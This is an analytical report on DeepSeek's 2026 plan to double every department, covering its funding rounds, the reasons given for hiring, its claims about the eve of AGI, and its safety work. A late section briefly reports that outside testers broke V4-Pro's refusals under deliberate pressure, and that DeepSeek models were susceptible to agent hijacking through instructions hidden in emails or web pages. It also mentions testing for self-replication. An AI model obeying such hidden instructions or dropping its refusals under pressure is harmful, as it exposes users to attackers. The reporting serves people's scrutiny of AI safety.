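| Assumed hiring | Cost per year (million yuan) | Share of the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people at 1.5 million yuan | 450 | 0.9% |
| 300 people at 3 million yuan | 900 | 1.8% |
| 840 people at 1.5 million yuan (growth from 160 to 1,000) | 1,260 | 2.5% |
| 290 people at 1.5 million yuan and ten at 100 million | 1,435 | 2.8% |

The last row allows for star researchers. 虎嗅 reported that competitors had offered individual core researchers from tens of millions of yuan to 100 million or more. The row overstates the likely cost, because such packages are usually spread over several years and paid largely in shares.

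DeepSeek could probably have paid for the campaign without outside investors. 虎嗅 repeated an estimate that High-Flyer makes a profit of about 5 billion yuan a year, and 450 million yuan is 9 per cent of that. But High-Flyer could not easily provide a market price for DeepSeek's shares, or tens of billions of yuan for computers.

Most of the money is probably for computing. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists computing infrastructure, hiring and model development as the main uses. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) calls computing power the central priority of the second round and mentions the planned data centre in Ulanqab. It also cites an analyst's forecast that leading Chinese models will grow to between 5 and 8 trillion parameters in 2027, several times the size of V4-Pro.

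DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 Huawei chips for Ulanqab. If each cost 100,000 yuan, a round number chosen only for illustration, the order would come to 16 billion yuan, enough to pay the 300 recruits for more than 35 years. 虎嗅 puts a single training run for V4 at over $500 million, about seven times the recruits' annual pay, but gives no source for the figure.

By September DeepSeek had also invested about 316 million yuan in the stock-market listings of the memory-chip maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). That sum would cover about 70 per cent of the recruits' pay for a year.

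Recruits cost more than their salaries, since every researcher also needs chips for experiments. Computing power therefore limits how many researchers DeepSeek can usefully hire. If it doubled its research staff without buying more chips, each researcher would have half as much computing power.

### The second round

DeepSeek was already discussing another round by mid-July. Jiang reported a valuation of about $70 billion, before new investment, in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (2026). One source explained that the first round had admitted only a few selected backers and left many others wanting to invest. After the leak from Liang's investor meeting, DeepSeek reportedly told backers that it was pausing the talks. By 5 August they had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, according to TechNode's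 *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026).

The target then rose to 80 billion yuan and later to about 100 billion. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026) makes clear that these were successive targets for one round, not amounts to add together. On 22 October Bloomberg reported 100 billion yuan, which Reuters could not immediately verify. The next day TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the round was complete. A week later The Information put the round at 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026).

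In November, the company register recorded a 21.1 per cent rise in DeepSeek's registered capital, to 19.92 million yuan, and a 17.265 per cent stake held by a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists the partnership's 31 new partners. Tencent and the CATL group each hold 9.57 per cent of the partnership, which fits reports that each invested 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities, the bank preparing DeepSeek's listing, hold 7.65 per cent each. Monolith holds 7.17 per cent, and the other partners include Meituan, China Telecom, the phone maker vivo and the carmaker Geely. JD.com, an investor in June, is not among the 31. State-backed investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money, compared with 2 per cent in the first round.

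The capital increase supports the reported total. The new money, 105.5 billion, is 21.1 per cent of 500 billion, and registered capital rose by exactly that percentage. This suggests a valuation of 500 billion before the investment and about 605 billion after it, slightly below the 615.5 billion reported in the press. However, the register records contributions of only 3.44 billion yuan to Hangzhou Chengyan, and neither 杨 nor Liu explains the difference.

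Investing in DeepSeek did not give the state more say in the company. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the second group of investors has no votes either, and that Liang's company is again the general partner. A person familiar with the deal told 杨 that some investors had asked for better terms and found almost no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted investors and turned at least one away. Liang kept almost all the votes, although his stake shrank. Reports put it at 82 to 84 per cent before outsiders invested, so the two rounds would have reduced it to a little over 60 per cent.

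The second round was complete by December 2026, except perhaps for minor details. 冯 had reported on 14 November that some funds were still finishing their paperwork, and the new partners appeared in the register within days. DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The two rounds total about 156.5 billion yuan, and a year's pay for the 300 hypothetical recruits would be 0.3 per cent of that.

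The listing could finally produce official staffing figures. A prospectus for a Shanghai listing has to give the number of employees by type of work and describe any option plan. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that DeepSeek aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and list in 2027.

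## Why DeepSeek needed more people

The investors' money made fast hiring easier, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek needed the extra people. The only reason given in the June notice is "as technology evolves". Cui Tianyi gave a fuller explanation on the record in September. Other explanations come from unnamed sources, or from commentators who inferred DeepSeek's motives from its actions.

### Cui's explanation: everything had grown

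Cui gave his reasons on 7 September, when he advertised the 150 engineering vacancies. According to Liu, he argued that anything in computing becomes far more complex as its volume grows. He said DeepSeek's data, machines, containers, training jobs, evaluation jobs, agent environments, users and requests were all increasing sharply. The existing back-end systems, the server software that users never see, might not cope with future demand, so DeepSeek needed people to upgrade, maintain and rewrite them.

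One unit of DSec, for example, creates about three million sandboxes a day, or 35 a second, for DeepSeek's agents to practise in. If one sandbox in 100,000 fails in some odd way, 30 fail each day. At 3,000 sandboxes a day, the same fault would appear about once a month, and an engineer could repair it by hand. At three million, engineers have to write and maintain a program that detects the fault and recovers from it.

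Most of this growth was in internal work. 智东西 lists eight specialities among the September vacancies. Only online services and the API, through which developers pay to use DeepSeek's models in their own programs, deal directly with customers. The other six include the platform on which researchers run experiments, internal development tools and data engineering.

Users are the weakest item on Cui's list, at least for the consumer app. The app had 129 million monthly users in June, 20.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to QuestMobile figures in 财能圈's *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (2026), a commentary. The two larger apps, Doubao and Qwen, both grew. Cui may have meant developers, or users of DeepSeek Harness, which had come out less than four weeks before.

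There is better evidence that requests were growing. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首次融资名单浮出水面，腾讯、宁德时代或参投，但其更需要学会向C端收费* (2026) reported that V4-Flash handled 3.65 trillion tokens in the last week of May, 32 per cent more than the week before. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek宣布：将大幅涨价* (2026) reported that the model processed 8 trillion tokens through the coding agent OpenCode on 1 August, though 5 trillion of them came from free trials. Some of that work may have run on other companies' servers, because anyone can host an open-weight model.

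Rising demand does not force every AI company to add staff. 白鲸实验室 reported that Moonshot had only about 300 people and had not added any after its Kimi K3 model became a hit. But if DeepSeek had 150 to 200 people in June, doubling would only bring it to about Moonshot's size or a little above, so Moonshot's example is a better argument against a target of 1,000 people than against the June plan.

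### Outages and "server busy" messages

DeepSeek's service had visible problems in the months before the notice. Its chatbot failed for more than ten hours on 29 and 30 March, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China’s AI Demand Surge* (2026). Baptista (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise*, gives 7 hours and 13 minutes, the length of the "major outage" on DeepSeek's status page. The chatbot's web page had never before had a major outage of more than two hours. On 3 April, users who tried to send messages or upload images got "server busy" errors for 17 minutes, according to the outage log IsDown. Complaints about busy servers and interrupted conversations continued around the release of V4 later that month, as the Chinese commentary outlet 字母榜 (2026) noted in *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走*.

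These failures fit Cui's account, but they don't show that DeepSeek lacked engineers. The company gave no reason for the March outage. Developers suggested a surge of users, back-end changes, or an update before the next model as possible causes.

The chip shortage that had limited V4-Pro since its release explains the "server busy" messages at least as well. In mid-November, almost five months after the notice, DeepSeek put new limits on its free chat service and told users it had too little computing power. Users could no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for seven days, or enter more than about 40,000 characters at once. One user reached the daily limit in under two hours, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek限额，C端付费的前奏？*.

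More staff would still help with a chip shortage, because they could improve the inference software so that each chip produces more answers. But better software cannot replace chips that Huawei has not yet delivered, and many of the engineers DeepSeek sought in September had probably not started by November.

### The reported gap in post-training

白鲸实验室 claimed that DeepSeek had neglected post-training and was now hurrying to catch up. The site presented this as its own understanding and named no source. Neither Liang nor Cui has said it publicly.

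DeepSeek's published work contradicts the strong version of the claim, that the company had no interest in post-training. Its researchers introduced a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO in 2024, and DeepSeek later used it in V4's post-training. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program rewards the answers that score above the group's average.

There are signs that DeepSeek lagged in one narrower area, training models for agent work. LabIndex counts five model updates by Zhipu aimed at agents and coding between early 2025 and about March 2026, four by MiniMax and three by Moonshot, and reports that DeepSeek updated less often. DeepSeek's V3.2 ranked twelfth by the amount of text that users of the agent program OpenClaw processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In September the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek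 fifteenth for general ability, behind Zhipu in seventh, Moonshot in ninth and Qwen in thirteenth, according to Liu. Rankings also depend on pre-training, computing power and how recently a company has released a model, so post-training may not be the main reason for DeepSeek's low position.

Closing such a gap would take many people. DeepSeek attributes V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better tasks and environments, and producing thousands of these in medicine, law or office work requires specialists and engineers.

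DeepSeek also lacked people outside research. Feng reported that it had no chief financial officer until late September 2026, when Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, took the job. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Tao that DeepSeek was building up engineering, operations and business services, which had been thin. Wang is an outsider, but his explanation covers more of the June list than the claim about post-training does.

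### The researchers who left

DeepSeek lost several prominent researchers in the year and a half before the notice. The table combines the accounts of 冯 and LabIndex.

| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan Chong | Janus-Pro, which handles images and text | Left in early 2025; chief scientist at the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai from January 2026 |
| Luo Fuli | V2 | Xiaomi, November 2025; heads its MiMo laboratory |
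| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general model | Tencent's Hunyuan team, late 2025 |
| Wei Haoran | DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from images | Left around February 2026; probably a large technology company |
| Guo Daya | R1 | ByteDance's Seed laboratory, April 2026; one of the heads of its agent work |

DeepSeek lost Guo to ByteDance, where his total pay could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to Wang (2026) in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*. The figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to LatePost, a Chinese business outlet. If the figure is right, Guo's annual pay would equal that of about 67 recruits at 1.5 million yuan each.

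DeepSeek responded mainly by giving employees' stock options a market price and asking investors not to poach its staff. Liang had begun working on a company valuation by about March. DeepSeek also kept its unusual working conditions. According to LabIndex, most employees leave between six and seven in the evening, and the company pays for sports courses and gyms. Reports of departures have since become rare, but less prominent employees can leave without press coverage.

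Poaching is a poor explanation for the size of the plan. DeepSeek could replace five researchers with five good hires. The losses could justify having several people who understand each important piece of work, so that one resignation does not stop it. But that would only explain hiring more researchers, and does little to explain the growth in finance or data centres.

The same competition also gave DeepSeek more people to hire from. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than a hundred moves by senior AI staff at China's large technology companies and leading start-ups over the past year. Nearly 70 technical staff had left ByteDance's Seed team alone. A headhunter told the outlet that fewer companies were still building their own general models. DeepSeek was one of the few that were, and after June it could also offer money and options. This helps explain why 2026 was a good year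 to recruit, but not why DeepSeek needed twice as many people.

### Prices, subscriptions and revenue

Some commentators thought DeepSeek was hiring to become a more commercial company. In May, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) linked Cui's appointment to a race for agents and revenue. Three weeks before the notice, 虎嗅网 argued that DeepSeek was caught in a vicious circle. Its app was a basic chatbot with few features worth paying for, so it earned nothing from ordinary users and could not afford enough computing power. Charging for advanced tools, it argued, would force DeepSeek to build them.

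Meanwhile, DeepSeek's prices were falling. In April it charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and expected to lower the price later in the year as Huawei produced more chips, according to Fortune (2026). In late May, a month before the notice, it made a temporary 75 per cent discount permanent (Cheng, 2026, *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts*).

DeepSeek reversed course after the funding. *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike* (Rao, 2026) mentions a peak-hour price increase, announced in mid-July to relieve the servers. On 13 August, DeepSeek announced a much larger increase, with off-peak rates at half the peak rates (DeepSeek, 2026). The table uses figures from 财能圈 and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

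| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price before the permanent cut | 0.1 | 24 |
| From 1 June | 0.025 | 6 |
| From mid-August, off-peak | 0.15 | 13.5 |
| From mid-August, peak | 0.3 | 27 |

The headline increase of 1,100 per cent applies only to cached input at peak hours, and matters most for agents, which rely heavily on the cache. The peak price of output rose by 350 per cent, but only to slightly above the standard spring price, and the off-peak price stayed well below that.

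DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", as Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) linked the increase to a need to make money. The new prices support both explanations. Charging less at quiet times encourages developers to move their work to those hours, which relieves the servers. But the off-peak output price also more than doubled, which crowding during working hours does not explain.

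The increase probably brought in a lot of money. 财能圈, without naming a source, gives a net loss of 715 million yuan for January to July on revenue of about 475 million, an annual rate of roughly $120 million. By October, according to the same commentary, annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, almost all of it from the API. If both figures are right, revenue was more than eight times its January to July average, which higher prices and growing use could together explain. The 450 million yuan a year that 300 recruits might cost would be over half of revenue at the earlier rate, but about 7 per cent at the later one.

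By the end of November, DeepSeek had not started charging users of its chat app, but it seemed to be preparing to. On 16 October it merged the Harness team with the teams for its website, app and developer platform into one product department under Cui, and advertised for designers and product managers. In November developers found code for usage limits and references to a "Coding Plan", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026), though DeepSeek had announced no subscription. 周 (2026), in *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？*, then found that the app displayed what each exchange would have cost at API prices, and the reporter's test came to less than 0.02 yuan.

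All of this happened after the notice, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek intended in June. In the unconfirmed transcript of the investor meeting, Liang says DeepSeek will not exploit its users for profit and does not set prices to maximise revenue. He also says further price cuts would not increase demand, which left open the possibility of raising prices.

### Which reasons fit every department

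Cui's explanation accounts for the most jobs. More machines and requests mean more work for the engineers who build back-end systems, run the cluster and plan data centres. But he was explaining 150 engineering vacancies ten weeks after the notice, and he did not apply the argument to lawyers or accountants. The gap in post-training could explain the jobs for researchers, data specialists and engineers who build test environments. A search for revenue could explain the product, legal and finance jobs, though DeepSeek would have needed legal and finance staff anyway once it had outside shareholders.

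字母榜 came closest to explaining the whole list in a commentary published the day after the notice. It argued that DeepSeek was changing from a research group into a company that must keep a service running for customers, and that such a company cannot depend indefinitely on its founder's will and a small team's momentum. On this view, the departments have to grow together because paying customers need contracts and someone to answer when the service fails.

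That explains why every department would grow, but not why each should at least double. If managers had estimated their staffing needs separately, the data-centre team and the finance office would have been unlikely to reach the same minimum. A single figure looks more like a decision about how big DeepSeek should become.

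## The claim that AGI is near, and DeepSeek's work on safety

DeepSeek put its plan to double every department straight after the lines about standing on the eve of AGI, as if one followed from the other. It did not explain the connection, define AGI, give a date for its arrival or offer evidence that it was close.

### What "the eve of AGI" asserts

Without a definition, nobody can show that the sentence is wrong. Xu explained AGI to readers as AI that "reaches or exceeds human capabilities", but that is the journalist's own wording. It is also stricter than the common definition, which covers only intellectual work. A system that could do most office jobs but couldn't repair a tap would meet the common definition but not Xu's.

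Like "eve", the Chinese word 前夜 can mean the night before an event or the whole period leading up to it. DeepSeek also told applicants they could witness a new epoch and become a "driving force" in AGI's development, so it presumably expected AGI within a recruit's career. But it wrote about humanity reaching AGI, and did not promise that DeepSeek would do so first.

Chen Deli, the senior researcher who made the Harness team public, had given a longer timescale at the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that he expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people and AI achieve more together. He said AI would begin to replace some jobs in five to ten years, and might replace human labour widely in ten to twenty. This timescale is compatible with an early arrival of AGI if employers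 take years to reorganise around it; otherwise, DeepSeek was using "eve" very loosely.

### Liang's route to AGI

Liang has said little about AGI in public. CGTN (2025) noted that he had given interviews only to Waves, in 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 interview, published under the outlet's Chinese name, Anyong, he said "our destination is AGI" to explain why DeepSeek designed new model structures when other Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. Counted from 2024, those estimates range from 2026 to 2034, so the June claim that AGI is near need not mean he had changed his mind.

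The leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting gives a much fuller account. It remains unconfirmed, but a source had already told the South China Morning Post that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors at an online meeting in May. DeepSeek's reaction to the leak also suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine. ChinaTalk relays a report that Liang was furious, and the pause in fundraising that Fan and Li reported came only days after the remarks spread.

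According to the Chinese text on Gelonghui, Liang told the investors that people define AGI differently, but this does not stop DeepSeek from aiming for it. He argued that AI already outperforms people when it has clear instructions and the complete context, but that in practice it almost never has the latter. A new employee spends about two months learning how a company works, after which a manager can say "ask Wang to come over" without explaining who Wang is, where he sits and how to approach him. Today's AI needs the explanation every time. Liang therefore thinks it cannot replace an employee until it can keep learning on the job.

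He described progress as a staircase. Language models came first, then models that reason in writing, then agents. The next step is continual learning, which DeepSeek's Frontier researchers are to work on. After that, he expects AI that develops its own next version, and finally robots that work in the physical world. He prefers this order because each step makes the next one easier. If AI can do research, for example, it can do much of the work of designing robots.

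DeepSeek had not solved the next step, continual learning. In *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, The Low Down's English translation of the questions and answers, Liang says that his researchers have many promising ideas for it but have made none of them work, and that nobody else has either. He also says that the route to AGI has "no critical point", though progress may speed up once AI helps with the research. This fits poorly with the June notice's description of 2026 as the eve of AGI, because a gradual arrival would have no single date.

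### Content to be six months behind

Niko McCarty, who visited DeepSeek shortly before the notice, reported that its staff seemed content to stay about six months behind US companies. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap for V4 is three to six months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly eight months.

Liang blamed the gap almost entirely on computing power. By his estimate, the largest US models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Training a model as large as the US ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, more than DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Ulanqab. In May it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, many of which had just arrived. If his figures are right, DeepSeek was content with second place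 partly because it lacked the computing power to catch up.

Anthropic's Mythos, a model released in April 2026 that can find security holes in software, shocked people at DeepSeek and prompted the company's first funding round, according to a report by The Information cited in The Strategist.

A steady lag also matters more if Liang is right that progress will speed up. If models improve twice as fast, an eight-month lag means twice as large a gap in ability.

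### How near AGI looked in late 2026

Liang's example of the new employee is a better test than any in the notice. By late 2026, AI could do a great deal when somebody supplied the context. Mythos could search unfamiliar code for weaknesses, a job previously done by specialists. DeepSeek's agents prepared many of V4.1-Flash's training tasks and could write a playable game without help.

Agents had also found a partial way around the missing context. An agent can look up who Wang is in the notes its harness saves, but the model itself has still learned nothing, and it has to find the right note among perhaps thousands. Much of the disagreement about how near AGI is concerns whether better notes and longer contexts can substitute for real learning. If they can, Liang's obstacle may be smaller than he thinks. Otherwise, AI could keep improving at well-described tasks for years without replacing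 the people who describe them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long made a more basic objection, that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size because they lack a world model. A world model is an internal picture of how the physical world behaves, which lets people predict the results of their actions. Liang told investors that world models have little to do with the limits of intelligence at this stage. Progress in programming supports Liang's view, since it came without the kind of world model LeCun has in mind. LeCun's objection is stronger for physical work. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said at the conference where Chen spoke that robotics still had a long way to go and faced bottlenecks in both data and model structure.

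The sentence in the notice is a defensible forecast if AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work and "eve" can cover several years. It is much weaker as a claim about the near future of robots, or about anything DeepSeek had built. The company's founder had told investors weeks earlier that the essential next step was unsolved.

### Why hire people if AI will soon do their work?

If AI will soon do most intellectual work, hiring several hundred people seems odd. Timing partly explains it, because an engineer hired in 2026 who is useful for three years has repaid the cost even if AI takes over the job in 2029. But that doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek was planning a larger permanent organisation.

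One reply is that people are still the bottleneck. Liang said DeepSeek was now quite certain that it needed AI to help build AGI. AI was already very useful for this, he said, but only when working alongside people. Each new model was meant first to help DeepSeek develop the next one faster. Other Chinese companies were doing something similar with American tools. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their own models.

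Liang did not say how much faster the research had become. Even a very large speed-up in one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole, because the other parts take as long as before. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole project, if that share takes no time at all |
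|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Until AI can do nearly everything, the work it can't do limits how fast progress goes, so it makes sense to hire people for that work. At DeepSeek, much of it was preparing data. Liang told investors that half of the core researchers were labelling data because the company couldn't afford to buy as many good examples as American companies could. He also said that more money would not speed this up much, since high-quality data takes time to build up.

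The weakness of this reply is that some of the remaining work can't be done until more chips arrive, and extra staff do not make them arrive sooner. Liang called computing power the biggest bottleneck and said talent was not one. He was comparing China with the United States, so DeepSeek could still have been short of people, but his remark hardly supports doubling the research staff. A series of faster model releases after new researchers arrived, without a matching increase in chips, would be better support.

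Evidence that DeepSeek needed people to run and check AI systems is easier to find. The 150 vacancies that Yicai Global reported in September were all for engineers, and the agent jobs of November involved judging agents' work. On this account, better AI creates jobs for a while because more agents produce more output to check. The explanation would be stronger if DeepSeek's engineering and evaluation teams kept growing faster than its research teams, and weaker if AI took over the checking too, as it has begun to do with DeepSeek's training tasks.

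The phrase may also be recruitment language, since a vague, exciting sentence commits the company to nothing. Yet DeepSeek has named AGI as its goal since 2023, and Liang pressed the same goal on investors in private, though he was asking them for money and so had to persuade them too. An internal forecast with a date, or a staffing plan that assumed AI would take over certain jobs, would show that the company acts on the belief that AGI is near. Without either, the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek sincerely expects AGI, chose the word "eve" to attract applicants, and hired for work that AI could not yet do alone.

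### No safety position in the published lists

Alignment is the work of making a model reliably do what its developers and users intend, and AI safety also includes preventing misuse. None of the June positions described by 姜 or The Strategist belongs to either field, although a company that expects AI to match people soon might be expected to hire specialists in keeping it under control. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines the 47 jobs on DeepSeek's site just before the notice and mentions no safety job among them, but it is a study of companies' commercial and technical strategies and did not set out to count such jobs.

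DeepSeek may include safety work in other jobs. For instance, people who prepare post-training data can write examples that teach a model when to refuse. But if DeepSeek has no safety department, doubling its existing departments will not create one.

The advertised job most closely related to safety could increase the risks as well as reduce them. The Strategist found that DeepSeek wanted data engineers for coding agents to work on a "Cybersecurity Special Project". Applicants needed "an attacker's perspective" and the ability to write code that exploits weaknesses in software, and they would train agents to find such weaknesses. Defenders need these skills to repair software before criminals attack it. DeepSeek did not explain the project's purpose in the advertisement.

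### Red teaming and DeepSeek's own tests

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems before release. McCarty reported that DeepSeek's staff said they did none. If that is true of the whole company, it conflicts with a public promise DeepSeek made in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that include red teaming. China's AI Industry Alliance drew up the commitments.

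Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek has done at least some testing. The company's R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and that an additional system that filtered risky conversations made its service safer. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news, reported in 2025 that a person familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had also tested for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not say which models it had tested, when, or what it found.

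The staff McCarty met may have been speaking only for their own teams, or may have meant that nobody did red teaming as a regular job. Outsiders might hear little of such work because, according to DIGITIMES, Chinese companies avoid publicising risks, as a model with a dangerous reputation has trouble with regulators and investors. DeepSeek is secretive about other matters too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing which public datasets it uses and how it collects text from the web. Its testing programme could be good or poor, but DeepSeek can't expect others to assume it is good if it keeps the results private.

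### Jobs before loss of control

McCarty also found the staff more worried about unemployment than about people losing control of AI. Chen's speech had a similar emphasis. He wanted technology companies to warn society which jobs were at risk, and later to act as "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought the speech deserved attention because DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. Chen also said that AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass people. Still, DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek remained committed to building AGI.

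Liang seems to have said less about the dangers than Chen did. ChinaTalk found that neither he nor the investors raised them in the leaked record of the four-hour meeting. The investors mostly asked about chips, money and competition. Liang did discuss hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He called them a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but was not treating as a priority.

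### What outside testers found

Outside tests suggest that DeepSeek trains its models to refuse harmful requests but does not make the refusals robust. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request they tried, but its safeguards failed under deliberate pressure, partly because of a weakness already known from an earlier model. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 withstood attacks much better than V4-Pro. Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are also open-weight models, did worse than Claude too, so the problem is not unique to DeepSeek.

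CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's 2025 models far more susceptible than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This finding is consistent with the two later studies, though CAISI is a US agency with an interest in unfavourable results about a Chinese competitor, and the models it tested are now old. Hijacking matters more now that DeepSeek has an agent product with over a million daily users.

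DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, as it did for R1, but it cannot impose them on people who download the weights and run the model themselves, or recall a version that turns out to be unsafe. Liang told investors that the company would probably keep even its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Any safeguards in those models would then have to work without DeepSeek's supervision.

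## How the plan was received

The first coverage of the plan hardly mentioned safety. One exception was Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), a news brief published about nine hours after the June notice. It relayed a warning from experts interviewed by Wired that competition without cooperation carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both China and the United States. "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment," an MIT scientist said. Most other reporters treated the notice as business news. They largely agreed on the facts, but some wrote about DeepSeek's money, some about its American rivals and some about the end of DeepSeek as a small company.

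### The first news reports

The simplest reports stayed close to the notice. AsiaOne published a few sentences, probably from Reuters, since they have a Beijing dateline and a Reuters photograph. They describe the hiring only as part of DeepSeek's "ongoing AI push". They also give the first funding round as $9.55 billion, while other outlets report $7.4 billion. AsiaOne is based in Singapore and seems to have used Singapore dollars without labelling them.

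Xu's report for the South China Morning Post consists almost entirely of what DeepSeek wrote, but one of the company's statements changed meaning in the headline and in later coverage. DeepSeek had written that it "never sought geniuses". The newspaper's headline rendered this as "seeks newcomers, not just AI geniuses", which suggests that DeepSeek wanted both. TechRadar's *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, which drew on Xu's article, took DeepSeek to be implying that it was not looking for geniuses "immediately", and so presented a long-standing principle as a temporary preference.

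Tam's Bloomberg report opened by describing DeepSeek as "fresh off a blockbuster fundraising" and stepping up its efforts against Chinese competitors and "global leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic". DeepSeek named no competitor in the passages that reporters quoted. The comparison with rivals came from earlier coverage of the funding. Three weeks before the notice, Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) had described an industry "seeking capital to take on marquee US names like OpenAI".

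The Wall Street Journal apparently made the same connection, but its report spread mostly through other outlets. ChinaTechNews.com summarized a Times of India article about the Journal's report and mentioned competition with "US generative AI heavyweights", a phrase that could have come from any of the three. 字母榜 also included the Journal's count of 27 job types in a Chinese-language commentary published the day after the notice.

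Semafor noted in mid-June that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and OpenAI $122 billion, about nine and sixteen times what DeepSeek raised in its first round. An analyst it cited thought it pointless for DeepSeek to try to match its US rivals' computing budgets. The competition for developers is closer. According to a longer version of the Bloomberg story, which Сизов published in Ukrainian, the share of OpenRouter users' tokens that went to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models fell from 72 to 33 per cent in the year to June 2026. But OpenRouter lets developers switch between models, so it attracts people who shop around, and its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI.

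Tam also reported that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 3.5 per cent in US trading. The notice came out at 9:35 am New York time, five minutes after the stock market opened, so traders could have reacted to it, but Tam gave no evidence that they did. It would also be odd for traders to sell a chipmaker's shares because a company was hiring people to build larger computing clusters.

Caixin Global (2026) cited its own sources, investors close to DeepSeek, who put the funding round at 50 billion yuan. On 27 June it reported that the round was complete, two days after Tam described it as still under way. DeepSeek had not confirmed the deal, so many articles combined a public document with information from unnamed people, and readers could easily mistake the whole story for an announcement by DeepSeek.

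### "Farewell to small and beautiful"

Chinese commentators were more interested in what would happen inside the company. TMTPost's *DeepSeek 告别小而美* ("DeepSeek says farewell to 'small and beautiful'", 2026) appeared the morning after the notice. Its subtitle described a move from a myth of saving money to an expansion that burns it. The commentary treated "all departments" as the main clue, arguing that a company short only of researchers would have asked only for researchers, so DeepSeek must have thought its whole organisation was holding it back. 字母榜 called the hiring a catch-up lesson in organisation.

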